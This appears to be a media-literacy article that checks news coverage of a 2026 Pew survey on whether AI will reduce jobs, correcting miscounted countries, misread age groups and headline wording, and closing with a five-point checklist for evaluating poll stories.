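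Euronews published the story in more than ten languages, and the versions differ on this point. The Hungarian version, Euronews' *Tanulmány* (2026), has "már" and the Spanish headline has "ya", both meaning "already", which indicates a change. The French version, Euronews' *La peur des pertes d'emplois liées à l'IA dépasse l'espoir* (2026), and the German, Italian, Polish and Portuguese headlines have no such word. The English title that appears when someone shares the article on social media also omits "now".

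The question asked what people expected, so "fear" and "hope" describe the results even less accurately. Many South Koreans, for example, expect job losses but are not mainly concerned about AI. Gallup did ask about feelings in 2026, and positive feelings were more common than negative ones in most countries.

Pew does have evidence of change on other subjects. The subtitle of the report by Lippert and colleagues mentions growing awareness of AI and growing concern "in some places", and Pew had also measured both in 2025. Horváth's headline describes the share of worried Hungarians as rising, which Pew could measure, but gives only a single figure, half, for those who expect job losses.

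### The count of 34 countries

TechSpot's article opens with a comparison that it says holds in "34 out of 37" countries, but the correct number is 36. The 34 is probably the number of countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common answer.

A careful reader could have noticed the problem from TechSpot's article alone. A few paragraphs later, TechSpot calls Nigeria the only country where people expect AI to create jobs, which leaves 36 countries where they don't.

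TechSpot overstated the result when it described Nigeria as the only country "to believe AI will create more jobs". That was the most common answer there by a narrow margin, but only 27% of Nigerians gave it.

TechSpot's headline, "Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market", is fair if it means that pessimists outnumber optimists in most countries, but wrong if it means that most people expect job losses, because only 46% did in the median country. The article gave that figure in its third paragraph, along with the medians for the other three answers, so readers who got that far could correct the headline.

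### Israel and four others

TechSpot also reported that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited about AI in daily life than mainly concerned. АПН listed five such countries: Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Both articles summarise the same Pew report, so at least one of them is wrong or is using an unstated definition.

АПН's list is more credible. It gives a percentage for each of the five countries, and its other figures match those from Pew and other outlets. South Korea's place on the list also fits earlier results. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned in 2025, and 21% were mainly excited in 2026, so concern would have had to rise by at least 5 points in a year to match excitement.

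TechSpot may have confused the only country with the top one, since Israel had the largest share of mainly excited people on the list, at 29%. It may also have counted only statistically significant leads. With 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.5, South Korea's lead would need to be about 5 points to pass the usual test. Bangladesh, where 10% were mainly excited, would need a lead of 3 or 4 points, so no more than about 6% could be mainly concerned. Israel could be the only country to pass such a test, but then the article should have called it the only clear case.

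Mainly excited people are a minority even in these five countries. In Bangladesh, fewer than 10% of adults were mainly excited and fewer than 10% were mainly concerned, so at least 80% must have been equally concerned and excited or given no answer. Calling Bangladeshis enthusiastic about AI would be a mistake, whichever list is right.

### Was the American figure new?

McClain and Park published the 71% figure on 18 August, and American technology sites covered it then. TechRadar reported the rise to 71%. TechSpot (2026) covered the same June survey but focused on the 52% of Americans who were more concerned than excited.

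The comparison between countries was new in September, when Pew released the other 36 results, which showed that the United States ranked third. TechSpot's September article gives that rank alongside the 7-point increase since 2024, so a reader could easily assume that both were new.

The date matters mainly because it helps readers tell whether two articles report separate polls. The August and September articles reporting that 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs describe the same set of interviews, but someone who read both might think a second poll had confirmed the first. If the original sample was 2 points too pessimistic, so was every article that repeated the figure.

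Repeating findings can also introduce errors. TechRadar put the share of Americans under 30 who expected fewer jobs in 2024 at 63%, but McClain and Park reported 61%. The 63% may come from another part of the same chart, which gives it as the 2026 figure for people aged 65 and over. TechRadar also described job replacement as the main concern of most people in that age group, but Pew had asked them whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, not what concerned them most.

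TechSpot's September article makes a similar slip with age groups. It describes people aged 18 to 34 as the most worried about job losses in several countries, then reports that concern in the United States grew most "among this demographic". But the largest increase in the American results was among people aged 18 to 29.

### How to check a story about a poll

Most of these mistakes are easy to find using Pew's September report, which has an appendix of detailed tables and a chapter on methodology. Five checks cover most of the possible errors.

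1. **Wording.** Find the exact question. Look for words in the story, such as "fear" or "main concern", that are not in it.
2. **Sample.** Find out who answered this question, how many of them there were and when. Pollsters often put a question to only some of the people or countries in a survey.
3. **Answers.** Find the percentage for every answer, including "not sure", and check whether the largest is more than half.
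4. **Comparison year.** If the story has "now", "already" or "growing", look for an earlier survey with the same question in the same countries.
5. **Counts.** For a phrase such as "in 34 countries", find out what a country had to do to be included.

In November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a short article from Sydney, *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), which combined two polls. It led with a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which 65% of respondents thought the potential risks of AI outweighed its potential benefits to society. It then added Pew's finding that 76% of Australians expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

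Xinhua's wording is acceptably close to Pew's question, since it kept the 20-year time frame and wrote that people "believe" AI will lead to fewer jobs. But Pew asked about jobs, while the other poll asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and a person can expect job losses and still think AI is worth having. In Australia, 76% expect fewer jobs and 65% think the risks outweigh the benefits. If both results describe the same public, at least 11% of Australians expect fewer jobs without thinking that the risks outweigh the benefits.

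Xinhua describes the sample only as "more than 30 countries" and "earlier in 2026". That is accurate but leaves out the number of Australians surveyed, which determines the margin of error for the 76% (probably about 3 points).

Xinhua reported only one of the four answers. The omission does little harm here because 76% gave that answer, so the others can't add up to more than about 24%. Omitting the other answers for Mexico or India would leave out the views of more than a third of the public.

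The Lowy Institute's figure was 52% in 2024, 64% in March 2026 and 65% in the latest poll. The increase since 2024 is large, but the one-point rise since March is within the margin of error, which would be about 3 points for the change even with 2,000 people in each poll. Readers who see Pew's 76% straight after the Lowy trend may assume that it has been rising too. It may have been, but Pew has no earlier figure for Australians on jobs to compare it with.

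The only ranking Xinhua gives is that Australians are "among the most likely" to be more concerned than excited about AI. Australia's 53% was the highest of the 37 countries, but the United States and Brazil were only 1 point behind, well within the margin of error, so "among the most likely" is a better description than "the most likely".
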